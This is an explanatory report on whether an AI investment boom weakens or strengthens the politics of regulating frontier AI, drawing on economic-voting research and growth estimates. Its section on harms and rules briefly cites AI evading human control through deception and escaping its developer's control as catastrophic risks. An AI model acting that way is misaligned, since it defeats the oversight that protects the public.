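# How AI-Fueled Economic Booms Could Change the Politics of Regulating Frontier AI

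## Why might an economic boom change how AI is regulated?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Since about 2023, these companies and their suppliers have spent heavily on data centers and chips, investors have bid up their shares, and the spending has contributed visibly to economic growth. This AI boom has come while governments are still deciding how strictly to regulate the systems it funds.

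An economic boom fueled by AI could affect how strictly governments regulate it. Voters tend to reward the party in power during good times, so politicians may hesitate to impose rules that could end them. People who gain from the boom may worry less about AI's dangers. Officials may also protect the industry without any pressure from voters. But prosperity could also lead to stricter rules, and so could opposition from people who resent the boom. Most of the evidence about AI itself comes from the United States, because most frontier developers and the largest boom in AI investment are there.

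### The harms and the rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The word "could" is deliberate because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A regulator who waits for proof of danger may therefore get it only after the model is in wide use.

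They also admitted that their definition was too loose to write into law. California's legislators later adopted a firmer one. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

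Safety regulation, meaning binding rules to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, addresses narrower concerns than most people have in mind when they worry about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. Safety regulation deals mainly with the first two. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs rules may be thinking of a layoff rather than a pandemic, so it is hard to tell how much voters support safety regulation.

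Some AI rules require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and stricter ones forbid release until a regulator approves. Reporting rules require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Liability rules make developers pay for harm their models cause. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found versions of these rules in bills now before Congress, including one that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

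Any claim that regulation threatens growth depends heavily on which form of regulation the speaker means. An approval requirement can delay a product and the revenue investors expect from it. A reporting duty costs companies little by comparison. Liability may cost a company nothing until an accident happens, although the prospect of it can make the company more cautious from the start.

Whether the rules are binding also matters. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as still voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that transparency commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, and asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI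 laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. If policymakers act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. A boom makes early action look more expensive, because regulation could sacrifice existing growth to prevent harm that is still partly a forecast.

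### How the economy affects votes

Economic voting is the tendency of voters to reward the incumbent party when the economy does well and punish it when the economy does badly. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier (2000), in *Economic Determinants of Electoral Outcomes*, surveyed more than 300 articles and books and judged the pattern robust across the world's democracies. In US national elections, the incumbent party usually means the president's party, even in races for Congress. Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, used that definition and found that prosperity helps the incumbent party's candidates for the House of Representatives. By this definition, the Republicans are the incumbent party now and will remain so after the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

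Voters may judge the economy by their own finances, which is called pocketbook voting, or by the state of the national economy, which is called sociotropic voting. A sociotropic voter whose wages have stalled may still back the government because the country seems to be prospering. In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, a study of congressional elections from 1956 to 1976, Kinder and Kiewiet found that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence on the vote.

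Voters may also judge a government by its past results (retrospective voting) or by what they expect from it (prospective voting). Political scientists have nicknamed the two types of voters "peasants" and "bankers," respectively.

*How Should Individual-Level Economic Voting Studies Measure Perceptions?* (Budi 2024) pooled 100 estimates from 32 articles to find which economic judgments best predict how people vote. People who viewed the national economy's recent past favorably had about 35 percent higher odds of voting for the incumbent. The odds were about 16 percent higher for people who viewed their own recent finances favorably, and about 3 percent higher for those optimistic about their own future finances. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is less certain than these figures suggest. *Voting and Popularity*, a review of some 45 years of research, is more cautious. It reports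 that backward-looking judgments of the national economy dominate the published work, but it also finds signs of self-interested and forward-looking voting.

If voters give the most weight to how they think the national economy has been doing, the AI boom could help an incumbent by improving that impression, even if it enriches few households. Promises of future abundance from AI would win few votes.

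### Regulation as a vote loser

The most direct argument is that growth makes safety regulation costly at the polls. For this to be true, a whole chain of steps has to hold:

1. AI investment raises output, employment or household wealth.
2. Voters notice.
3. They credit the government, or the politicians who kept the rules light.
4. They believe that safety regulation would put the growth at risk.
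5. Politicians expect to lose votes by regulating, and hold back.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, but the steps resemble a scheme that political scientists already use. Moffett's *Identification of an Upper Bound for Retrospective Voting* adopts Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's division of retrospective voting into four steps: observing results, evaluating them, attributing them to someone and voting on that judgment. Much of the research is on attribution, and its central idea is clarity of responsibility, meaning how easily voters can tell who is responsible for what happened.

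*Quality Control*, a study of retrospective voting, explains that even researchers typically cannot use ordinary election data to separate an incumbent's effect on the economy from outside influences. Voters have less information, and party loyalty biases how they interpret it. To limit these problems, Moffett studied elections in local union branches, where members know who negotiates their contracts and there are no party labels. Moffett compared branches in industries that the Covid-19 recession hit hard with branches in industries that largely escaped it. The shock cut the odds of a branch's chief officer staying in the post by about 16 percent, which Moffett thought was a surprisingly small effect for such severe damage. Voters in a national election have a much harder time judging who is responsible for the economy.

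The fourth step is unnecessary, however, if politicians themselves believe that regulation hurts growth. Retrospective voters punish bad results whether or not they know the cause. A president who believes that an approval requirement would slow investment before the next election therefore has a reason to avoid it, even if no voter would connect the slowdown with the rule. The benefits of regulation do little to offset this incentive, because voters cannot see the disasters it prevents.

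The argument would be weaker if politicians who backed strict rules during the boom did no worse than similar colleagues who opposed them, or if voters saw the boom clearly and wanted strict rules anyway. There is some evidence of the second. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a poll shortly before the 2026 midterm elections in which voters in those states backed safety measures over winning the AI race. But elections depend on an issue's salience, the weight it carries when people choose how to vote, and a voter can favor AI rules in a poll but vote based on the price of groceries.

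### Keeping the governing party, and its policy

Even if voters have no opinion about AI regulation, growth could affect it by keeping the incumbent party and its AI policy in place. The first three steps are much the same as before. The economy must grow, voters must notice, and they must credit the incumbent party. The party must then gain enough votes to change who wins, and it must stick to its policy. The opposition must also have been likely to regulate differently. Entrenchment, an advantage that lasts over several elections, would require more than a single victory.

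Before the midterms, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* described how a boom might help Republicans. The Trump administration had bet openly on AI, with executive orders to speed up data center construction and curb state AI laws. If the boom produced visible growth and the administration could credibly claim to have accelerated it, its supporters could argue that the administration had been right to back AI.

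An incumbent's defeat during strong growth would count against the hypothesis, though one defeat might have many causes. Evidence that AI policy does not depend much on who governs would be more damaging, and there is already some from 2026. The administration had promised a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but by December, according to Hashim and colleagues, it was in effect approving advanced models before their release. If a party can change its policy that much while in office, keeping it there does little to preserve any particular set of rules.

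### A public readier to accept danger

A boom could also change what people want from AI regulation. People would first have to benefit from the boom, or think that the country does, and connect the benefit with AI. They would then have to become less concerned about AI's dangers and either ask for weaker rules or stop asking for strong ones, and politicians would have to respond. This could happen under any government because it doesn't depend on voters crediting a party for the boom.

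An economic boom could weaken demand for AI regulation through two changes that are easy to confuse. People might accept more danger from AI because it now benefits them more, even though their risk tolerance, meaning how much danger they will accept for a given benefit, is the same as before. Or they might become more relaxed about danger in general, and so accept more of it even if AI's benefits had not grown. The first change should reverse if the benefits stop, but the second might last.

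The hypothesis would be less plausible if support for strict rules held steady or rose during the boom, especially among those who gain most, such as shareholders and workers who build data centers. A single poll cannot settle this because it doesn't show what people would have thought without the boom.

### Officials who need no prompting

An economic boom could discourage officials from regulating AI even if voters do not notice the boom. Governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, which gives firms influence even when they do not lobby. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. If the AI industry becomes important to something officials care about, and they believe that regulation would drive it away or slow it down, they hold back from regulating it.

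Rivalry with other countries can work in the same way. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. In the poll they report, slightly fewer than half of US adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, while about eight in ten said so of keeping AI under human control. If the president's priority came from voters, those figures would probably be closer.

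Campaign money is a mixed case because the pressure comes from the AI industry but works through elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. GZERO Media reported that it had $125 million to oppose candidates of both parties who favor AI regulation.

Lenient rules that most voters oppose would fit this explanation and be evidence against the idea that politicians are doing what voters want. Strict rules at the height of an investment boom would be evidence against this explanation. So would finding that officials in places with no AI industry are just as lenient as officials whose budgets depend on one.

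### Why the direction is not obvious

All four arguments suggest that a boom would weaken regulation, but each has a plausible counterargument. As people grow richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, but they value staying alive at least as much as before, so they may be willing to give up more income for safety. If so, a boom should raise demand for regulation, and a rich country should be the first to decide it can afford to wait for a safer model.

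A boom can also be unpopular while it lasts. GZERO Media reported that US electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025 and that data centers accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in electricity demand. It also cited a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and another in which 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce employment. People who associate the boom with higher power bills and threats to their jobs have no reason to thank the government for it. They may welcome rules that slow it down, including safety rules written to prevent other harms.

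Many people evidently want both economic growth and AI safety. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Most also rated growing the US economy as highly important. Poll respondents can support both goals, but a politician voting on an approval requirement may have to choose between them.

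## How large is the AI boom, and how much of it do voters notice?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the government's upward revision, from 3.4 percent, to consumer spending, software and the AI buildout. The buildout is the physical part of the boom: data centers, chips, networking and power. AI therefore produced part of the growth that voters may reward. Estimates of AI's share of recent US growth range from almost nothing to three-quarters or more, mainly because economists count different things.

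In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman puts spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, already more than in the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that AI infrastructure investment could average 2.8 percent of GDP over the buildout, a larger share than railroad investment reached at its peak.

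### How imports change the arithmetic

The highest estimates count all company spending. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026. The economy grew 2.0 percent, so these categories accounted for 76 percent of growth. David Sacks, who had just left as President Trump's AI adviser, rounded this to 75 percent and used it to argue against slowing AI down.

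Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points in the same quarter, which by the same method is 54 percent of growth. The two shares add up to 130 percent, so something else must have pulled growth down. Imports explain much of this, since the research group CEPR (2026) reported that they surged and subtracted significantly from growth that quarter.

GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from what people buy:

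GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other items, such as investment, include goods made abroad. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of servers, including $90 million of equipment from Taiwan and Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $90 million, and GDP rises by $10 million. Someone who looks only at investment will credit AI with ten times as much growth as it caused.

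*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), subtracts technology imports from technology investment to estimate its net contribution to US growth in 2025. In the first quarter, the investment seemed to add more than one percentage point to growth, but its net contribution was less than 0.3 points. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it averaged about 20 percent of growth over the nine months. Nvidia and other US firms design the chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad.

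Correcting for imports can remove nearly all of AI investment's contribution to growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports, and that imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Gizmodo quoted Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. One of the most famous high figures came from Furman himself, who calculated that without information processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

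Imports explain most of the disagreement, but other choices matter too. The categories are broader than AI, since they include accounting software and, in Bove's count, research in every industry. Companies also spent heavily on technology before the boom, so only the increase over the usual amount should be attributed to AI. And if data centers use land, materials and workers that would otherwise have gone into homes or factories, other spending would have replaced some of the AI spending in an economy without AI. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, made this last objection in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), whose title gives the Oxford Economics estimate.

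Investment figures can also understate AI's contribution because they leave out what data centers produce once they open. Carpinelli and her colleagues calculated that a rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. They also found that technology accounted for about 40 percent of economic growth in the first half of 2025, measured by what industries produce instead of what buyers spend. But that share includes much of the information technology sector, not only AI, and the rental figures assume that data centers stay fully booked.

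### Furman's simulation

In November 2026, Furman asked how large the economy would be if the AI buildout had never happened. He used FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It covers households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and the Fed's economists estimated about 60 of its 284 equations from decades of data.

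Furman measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then assumed that imports made up 75 percent of it, based on import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. On that assumption, imports accounted for about one percentage point of the 1.3. Based on trade data, Furman thinks the import share may be higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.

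The model also has the Federal Reserve raise interest rates when AI spending pushes up output and inflation. Higher rates shrink home building and other sectors that depend on borrowing, which cancels part of the gain. Finally, Furman added the stock market gains that came with the buildout.

| Scenario | GDP, compared with no boom | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | 0.3 percent higher | 0.1 point lower |
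| Buildout and stock market gains, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6 percent higher | 0.3 point lower |
| Buildout alone, steady at 1.6 percent of GDP, end of 2028 | 0.45 percent higher | 0.25 point lower |
| Buildout alone, growing by a further 0.5 percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | 0.7 percent higher | 0.35 point lower |

These figures are changes in the level of GDP, so they can't be compared directly with yearly growth rates. If GDP would have been $100 without the boom, it is now $100.60, a gain that built up over time. The buildout's own 0.3 percent accumulated over about nine quarters, or roughly 0.13 percentage points of growth a year. That is close to Goldman Sachs's latest estimate of 0.1 points, which the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026), in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*, also attributed to imported hardware.

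AI spending adds to economic growth only while it keeps rising. In Furman's steady scenario, companies keep spending a record share of GDP on data centers for two years, until the end of 2028, but this adds only another 0.15 percent to GDP over that period. If voters respond to recent growth, a boom that had merely held steady would give a president's party little help in 2028.

In the FRB/US model, positive and negative shocks have roughly mirror-image effects, so the end of the boom would look like its beginning in reverse, only faster. If the buildout stopped and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would hurt but fall far short of a recession. Capital Economics takes a similar view, provided demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says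 AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

A model based on ordinary times may miss the effects of a panic. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn agreed that lower imports would largely offset the lost investment, but warned that disorderly markets would create uncertainty and reduce spending further. Furman also says that his is just one model. It leaves out productivity gains, which he thinks are just becoming visible but are still small.

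### The stock market's share

Half of the GDP gain in Furman's simulation comes from the stock market. Households tend to spend more when their shares or homes rise in value, which economists call the wealth effect. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

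Each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by only two or three cents a year, but stock wealth has grown enough for the total effect to be large. Chinn cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic, published by France's central bank, that rising stock wealth produced about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Consumption is about 68 percent of GDP, so that would be nearly 0.7 percentage points of demand. Their estimate covers all shares, though, and the market might have risen somewhat without AI. The University of Hawaiʻi's *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports Byron Gangnes's finding that AI-related stock gains alone added between $255 billion and $509 billion to consumer spending since late 2022. He calculated that without AI investment and AI-related stock wealth, growth over the past year would have been lower by between half a percentage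 point and just over one point.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers' incomes, also found that the stock market matters more than the buildout. Its briefing notes, *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, examine the categories of investment that AI might raise. These categories added 0.4 points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025, so EPI attributes the excess of about 0.35 points to AI. That figure does not subtract imports, which EPI suggests could easily be a third or more of the equipment. With the wealth effect included, the total comes near one point only if rounded up "aggressively." A later EPI summary, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, put the total higher, at over a percentage point.

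Furman's smaller result is more useful for judging what the boom has done for incumbents, because it subtracts imports and allows for higher interest rates. But even by the larger estimates, most of the growth had other causes. American consumers would still have been spending without AI, and the economy would still have been growing.

### Little effect yet on productivity and jobs

So far AI has affected the economy mainly through spending. In the longer term, it could raise productivity, or output per hour of work, which would allow wages to keep rising. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), technologies of this kind usually improve and get cheaper first, then firms invest in them and adopt them, and only then do productivity and employment measurably change.

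The United States seems to be in the middle of that sequence. Federal Reserve staff found that AI adoption is growing quickly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, working paper 2026-074, largely completed in June 2026). They judged AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their existing capacity.

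The effects on employment also look small and somewhat mixed. Carollo and colleagues found some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. They found a clearer effect on prices. Data centers have driven up the cost of memory chips and other components, and software has become more expensive too, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together these increases raised headline inflation.

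### What households see

Furman's 0.6 percent of GDP is about $200 billion a year, or roughly $600 for each US resident. His 0.3-point fall in unemployment means about half a million more people in work. These benefits are real, but few of the people who receive them could trace them to AI. A waiter who has a job because customers feel richer has no way of knowing that. People also cannot see a slump that did not happen. AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund credits AI spending with reducing the economic damage from higher energy prices caused by war in the Middle East, but people still saw the higher prices.

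Shareholders can see their gains directly, but Federal Reserve data have long shown that the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares. If the market rises by 20 percent, a family with $20,000 in a retirement fund gains $4,000 and, at 2.7 cents per dollar gained, spends about $108 more a year. A family with $2 million in shares gains $400,000 and spends $10,800 more. EY's *US GDP (Q2 2026 – second estimate)* (2026) described shrinking incomes among households from the lower to the upper middle of the income range, while company profit margins were at a record high.

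The boom most clearly creates jobs in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above its trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Much of this work is temporary. Bove cites Brookings researchers who found that the local benefits of a typical large data center decline substantially once construction ends, because few people work there afterward. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, forecasts 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones.

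Builders have also lost work elsewhere. Furman found that over the past year, construction spending outside homes, data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22 percent. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building shrank at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter as data center investment squeezed it out.

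Higher interest rates are part of the squeeze, and they reach people who have no other contact with the AI industry, including families who cannot afford a mortgage and may not realize that the boom could be part of the reason. The buildout arrived when the Fed already considered the economy at full employment and inflation was above its target, so the extra demand gave the Fed a reason to raise rates. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, reported the New York Fed president's concern that the spending behind US growth could lead to moves that hurt the AI industry and household budgets.

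Prices are easier to notice. Brown reported that consumer prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier and that inflation-adjusted consumer spending had stalled. AI accounts for only part of the inflation, since fuel prices have soared for other reasons. Voters can more easily connect electricity bills with AI, because a data center is a visible local user of power. GZERO Media's figures on electricity prices and demand do not show how much of the 2025 price rise data centers caused, but a household whose bill rises after a data center opens nearby may blame the data center anyway.

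The labor market is also weaker than the growth figures suggest. Bove reported that US employers added only 156,000 jobs in all of 2025, and would have cut jobs overall without hiring in health care. HRD America reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, although unemployment was only 4.0 percent. A graduate looking for a first job would notice such a market even if a worker with a secure job hardly did.

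Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, fewer than the extra construction jobs it links to data centers. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month in total. Companies may also blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, or not mention AI when it is the cause. These layoffs are too few to show up clearly in the national economy, but they give workers something specific to fear.

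Most households can therefore connect the boom's costs with AI more easily than its benefits. A voter who judges the government by the national economy could still be impressed by 4.3 percent growth, whatever caused it.

### What a much larger boom would look like

More data center spending alone is unlikely to transform growth. Goldman Sachs thinks AI's boost to the U.S. economy is close to its peak (Lichtenberg, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026), but also expects AI to remain the main force behind business investment in 2027 (Reuters, *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026). Both can be true because spending that stays high without rising adds little to growth.

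A much larger boom would have to come from faster productivity growth, and the two forecasts compared in EPI's briefing notes vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity growth by about 0.15 percentage points a year over a decade, which would leave output per hour about 1.5 percent higher at the end. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points a year, or closer to 1 point after allowing for other technologies that AI would displace, and even the lower figure would raise output per hour by about 10 percent over the decade. The optimistic forecast has a precedent in the mid-to-late 1990s, when, EPI notes, productivity growth sped up by about 1.5 points and American workers did well.

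Other economists expect faster growth to arrive sooner. Gad Levanon forecasts average growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter estimated how productive AI must become to justify what technology companies are spending, assuming that companies will build data centers until one more would earn no profit. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, they found that the AI sector's productivity would rise by 170 percent, the sector would grow to between 8 and 39 percent of the economy, and GDP would be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. These estimates are based on the expectations implied by the companies' spending, and will be wrong if those expectations are wrong.

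The same EconoTimes article describes a bet on whether real GDP per person in the United States will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. Such a year would add about $15,000 per resident, equal to seven years of growth at 2 percent, and the gain would be large enough to detect without a simulation. But a jump that large would probably require AI to take over much of the work people do, and many voters could therefore lose their jobs in the same year that the average American became much richer.

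## How much does economic growth help the party in office?

The best-known estimate is that an extra percentage point of growth in an election year gives the president's party about two-thirds of a percentage point more of the vote. That could decide a close election, but a party gains more by running a sitting president and loses far more after two terms in the White House. Furman's simulation suggests that the AI boom has so far added well under half a point a year to growth, so its direct help to the president's party should be even smaller.

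### Fair's vote equation

The estimate comes from Ray Fair, a Yale economist who first published an equation for presidential elections in 1978. As Fair, in *Vote Equations*, explains, he uses no polls, only economic data and a few facts about who holds office. He settled the form of the equation before the 1992 election and since then has only re-estimated its coefficients after each election. PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation* gives the version he published in 2018, which predicts the Democratic share of the votes cast for the two main parties. Rewritten to show the share of the president's party, it becomes:

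vote share = base + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

The base is 48.27 percent when a Democrat is president and 52.15 percent when a Republican is, because the equation slightly favors Republicans. The other terms work as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the vote share of the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| G | Growth in real GDP per person in the first three quarters of the election year, at an annual rate | +0.67 points for each point of growth |
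| P | Average annual inflation over the 15 quarters before the election | −0.72 points for each point of inflation |
| Z | Number of those 15 quarters in which GDP per person grew faster than 3.2 percent a year | +0.79 points for each quarter |
| DPER | Whether the president is running again | +2.25 points if so |
| DUR | How long the party has held the White House | No effect after one term, −3.76 points after two, and more after that |
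| WAR | The elections of 1920, 1944 and 1948 | +3.25 points |

Fair has since updated the coefficients, so the current ones will differ a little, but their relative sizes are more important. A party seeking a third consecutive term would need about five and a half extra percentage points of election-year growth to offset voters' desire for a change.

In the theory behind the equation, which Fair (2026) describes in *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share*, voters look at how the economy did under each party and choose the one they expect to leave them better off. When he tested this on elections from 1916 onward, he found that voters judged only the party in power and ignored how the opposition had done when it last governed. The theory allows for people who vote for the same party all their lives, as long as some swing voters respond to the economy.

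Because of the Z term, a small difference in growth during the AI boom can change the predicted vote. The economy grew at a 4.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, which is above the 3.2 percent threshold even after allowing for population growth. By this equation, that quarter alone is worth about 0.8 points to the Republican candidate in 2028, whereas growth of 3.1 percent per person would have been worth nothing. Fair uses the threshold to count how often people heard good economic news during a term, though nobody votes by such an exact cutoff.

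### Household income in place of GDP

The political economist Douglas Hibbs used a different measure of prosperity. In *Bread and Peace Voting in U.S. Presidential Elections* (2000), he explained results since 1952 with just two variables. "Bread" is growth in real disposable income per person, meaning income after taxes and inflation. "Peace" is the number of American military deaths in foreign wars that the United States entered without being attacked. In words:

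vote share = a constant + b × average income growth over the term − c × war deaths relative to population

Hibbs's model averages income growth over the president's term, giving more weight to recent quarters. His estimates of the weights have varied from one election to the next, but in later versions each quarter counts about 0.9 times as much as the one after it. An extra percentage point of income growth, sustained for the whole term, adds roughly four points to the vote share of the president's party. The model's war variable mostly accounts for 1952 and 1968, when the Democrats lost the White House during the Korean and Vietnam wars although incomes had been rising.

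The choice between GDP and disposable income makes a large difference in an investment boom. Spending on a new data center adds to GDP, except for the part spent on imports, but it raises disposable income only to the extent that people earn more from it. Rising share prices do not add to disposable income, because the official measure leaves out capital gains. But the measure subtracts the taxes people pay on those gains, so a stock market boom can lower measured disposable income.

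Economic growth and real disposable income diverged before the 2026 midterms. Rattner (2026), in *The Trump Economy and Midterm Projections*, put economic growth over the previous year at 2.1 percent. A month earlier, Scher (2026), in *This Is the Biggest Reason Why a Blue Wave is Probably Coming*, had pointed out that real disposable income was down and argued that nothing makes voters angrier with the party in power. If Hibbs is right that income is the better measure, voters had little reason to reward that party, however much companies were spending on chips.

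### What one point of growth is worth

A worked example for 2028 shows how much growth can do. President Trump cannot run again and his party will have held the White House for one term, so DPER and DUR are both zero. Suppose that inflation averages 3 percent over the term, that there are three quarters of strong growth, and that GDP per person grows at 2 percent in the election year. These are illustrative figures, not forecasts. Fair's equation then gives the Republican candidate:

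52.15 + (0.673 × 2) − (0.721 × 3) + (0.792 × 3) = 53.7 percent

The base for a Republican president's party is 52.15. If incomes and output per person both grow by 3 percent instead of 2, the result rises by 0.67 points to 54.4 percent.

The equation's standard error is about 3 percentage points. If its errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of results should fall within 3 points of the prediction, and 95 percent within about 6. The 95 percent range for the 54.4 percent forecast is therefore about 48 to 60 percent, so the party in office could still lose. Uncertainty about the coefficients would widen this range further.

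In an otherwise tied race, however, 0.67 points would raise the incumbent party's chance of winning the popular vote from 50 percent to about 59 percent.

Hibbs's model implies a larger effect. His weights give the last four of 15 quarters about 43 percent of the average, so an extra point of disposable income growth in that year alone raises the average by 0.43 points and the incumbent party's vote share by about 1.7 points. But it is harder for data centers to add a point to disposable income growth than to GDP growth.

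Furman's simulation implies that the buildout and the stock market gains together have raised growth by a little under 0.3 points a year. Multiplying that by Fair's coefficient gives the party in office about 0.2 points more of the vote, which would raise its chance of winning a tied race from 50 percent to about 52. If AI also added a quarter of a point a year to inflation over the whole term, the gain would disappear. By the University of Hawaiʻi's highest estimate, the boom added just over a point to growth, which would give the party about 0.7 points more of the vote.

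### Why the election year counts most

For decades, researchers assumed they knew how far back voters look. According to Achen, Harold Gosnell and his co-workers used four-year economic changes for Wisconsin and Pennsylvania but one-year changes in corn prices for Iowa, and never remarked on the difference. Gerald Kramer later used national election returns and found that personal income mattered more than unemployment or inflation. He also assumed that voters have short memories, without testing whether they consider a longer period.

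Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels tested it in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) and found that income growth in the last few months before a presidential election predicts the result well, while growth earlier in the term predicts very little. A president could lose after three good years and a poor fourth, while another with the opposite record won. Growth in one year is a poor guide to growth over four, so voters who reward it are often rewarding luck. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) compares this to choosing a president largely by tossing a coin.

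Voters seem to give the election year extra weight without meaning to, rather than because they think a new president needs time and only the later years reflect the president's own work. In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) used surveys and experiments to study how voters judge the economy. People said they meant to judge presidents on growth over the whole term, but when participants saw the economy's record year by year, they gave the last year the most weight. Growth over a whole term is hard to work out from memory or from a list of annual rates, so people relied instead on how the economy was doing at the end, which was easier to recall. When Healy and Lenz gave participants the total growth over the term, the bias toward the election year disappeared.

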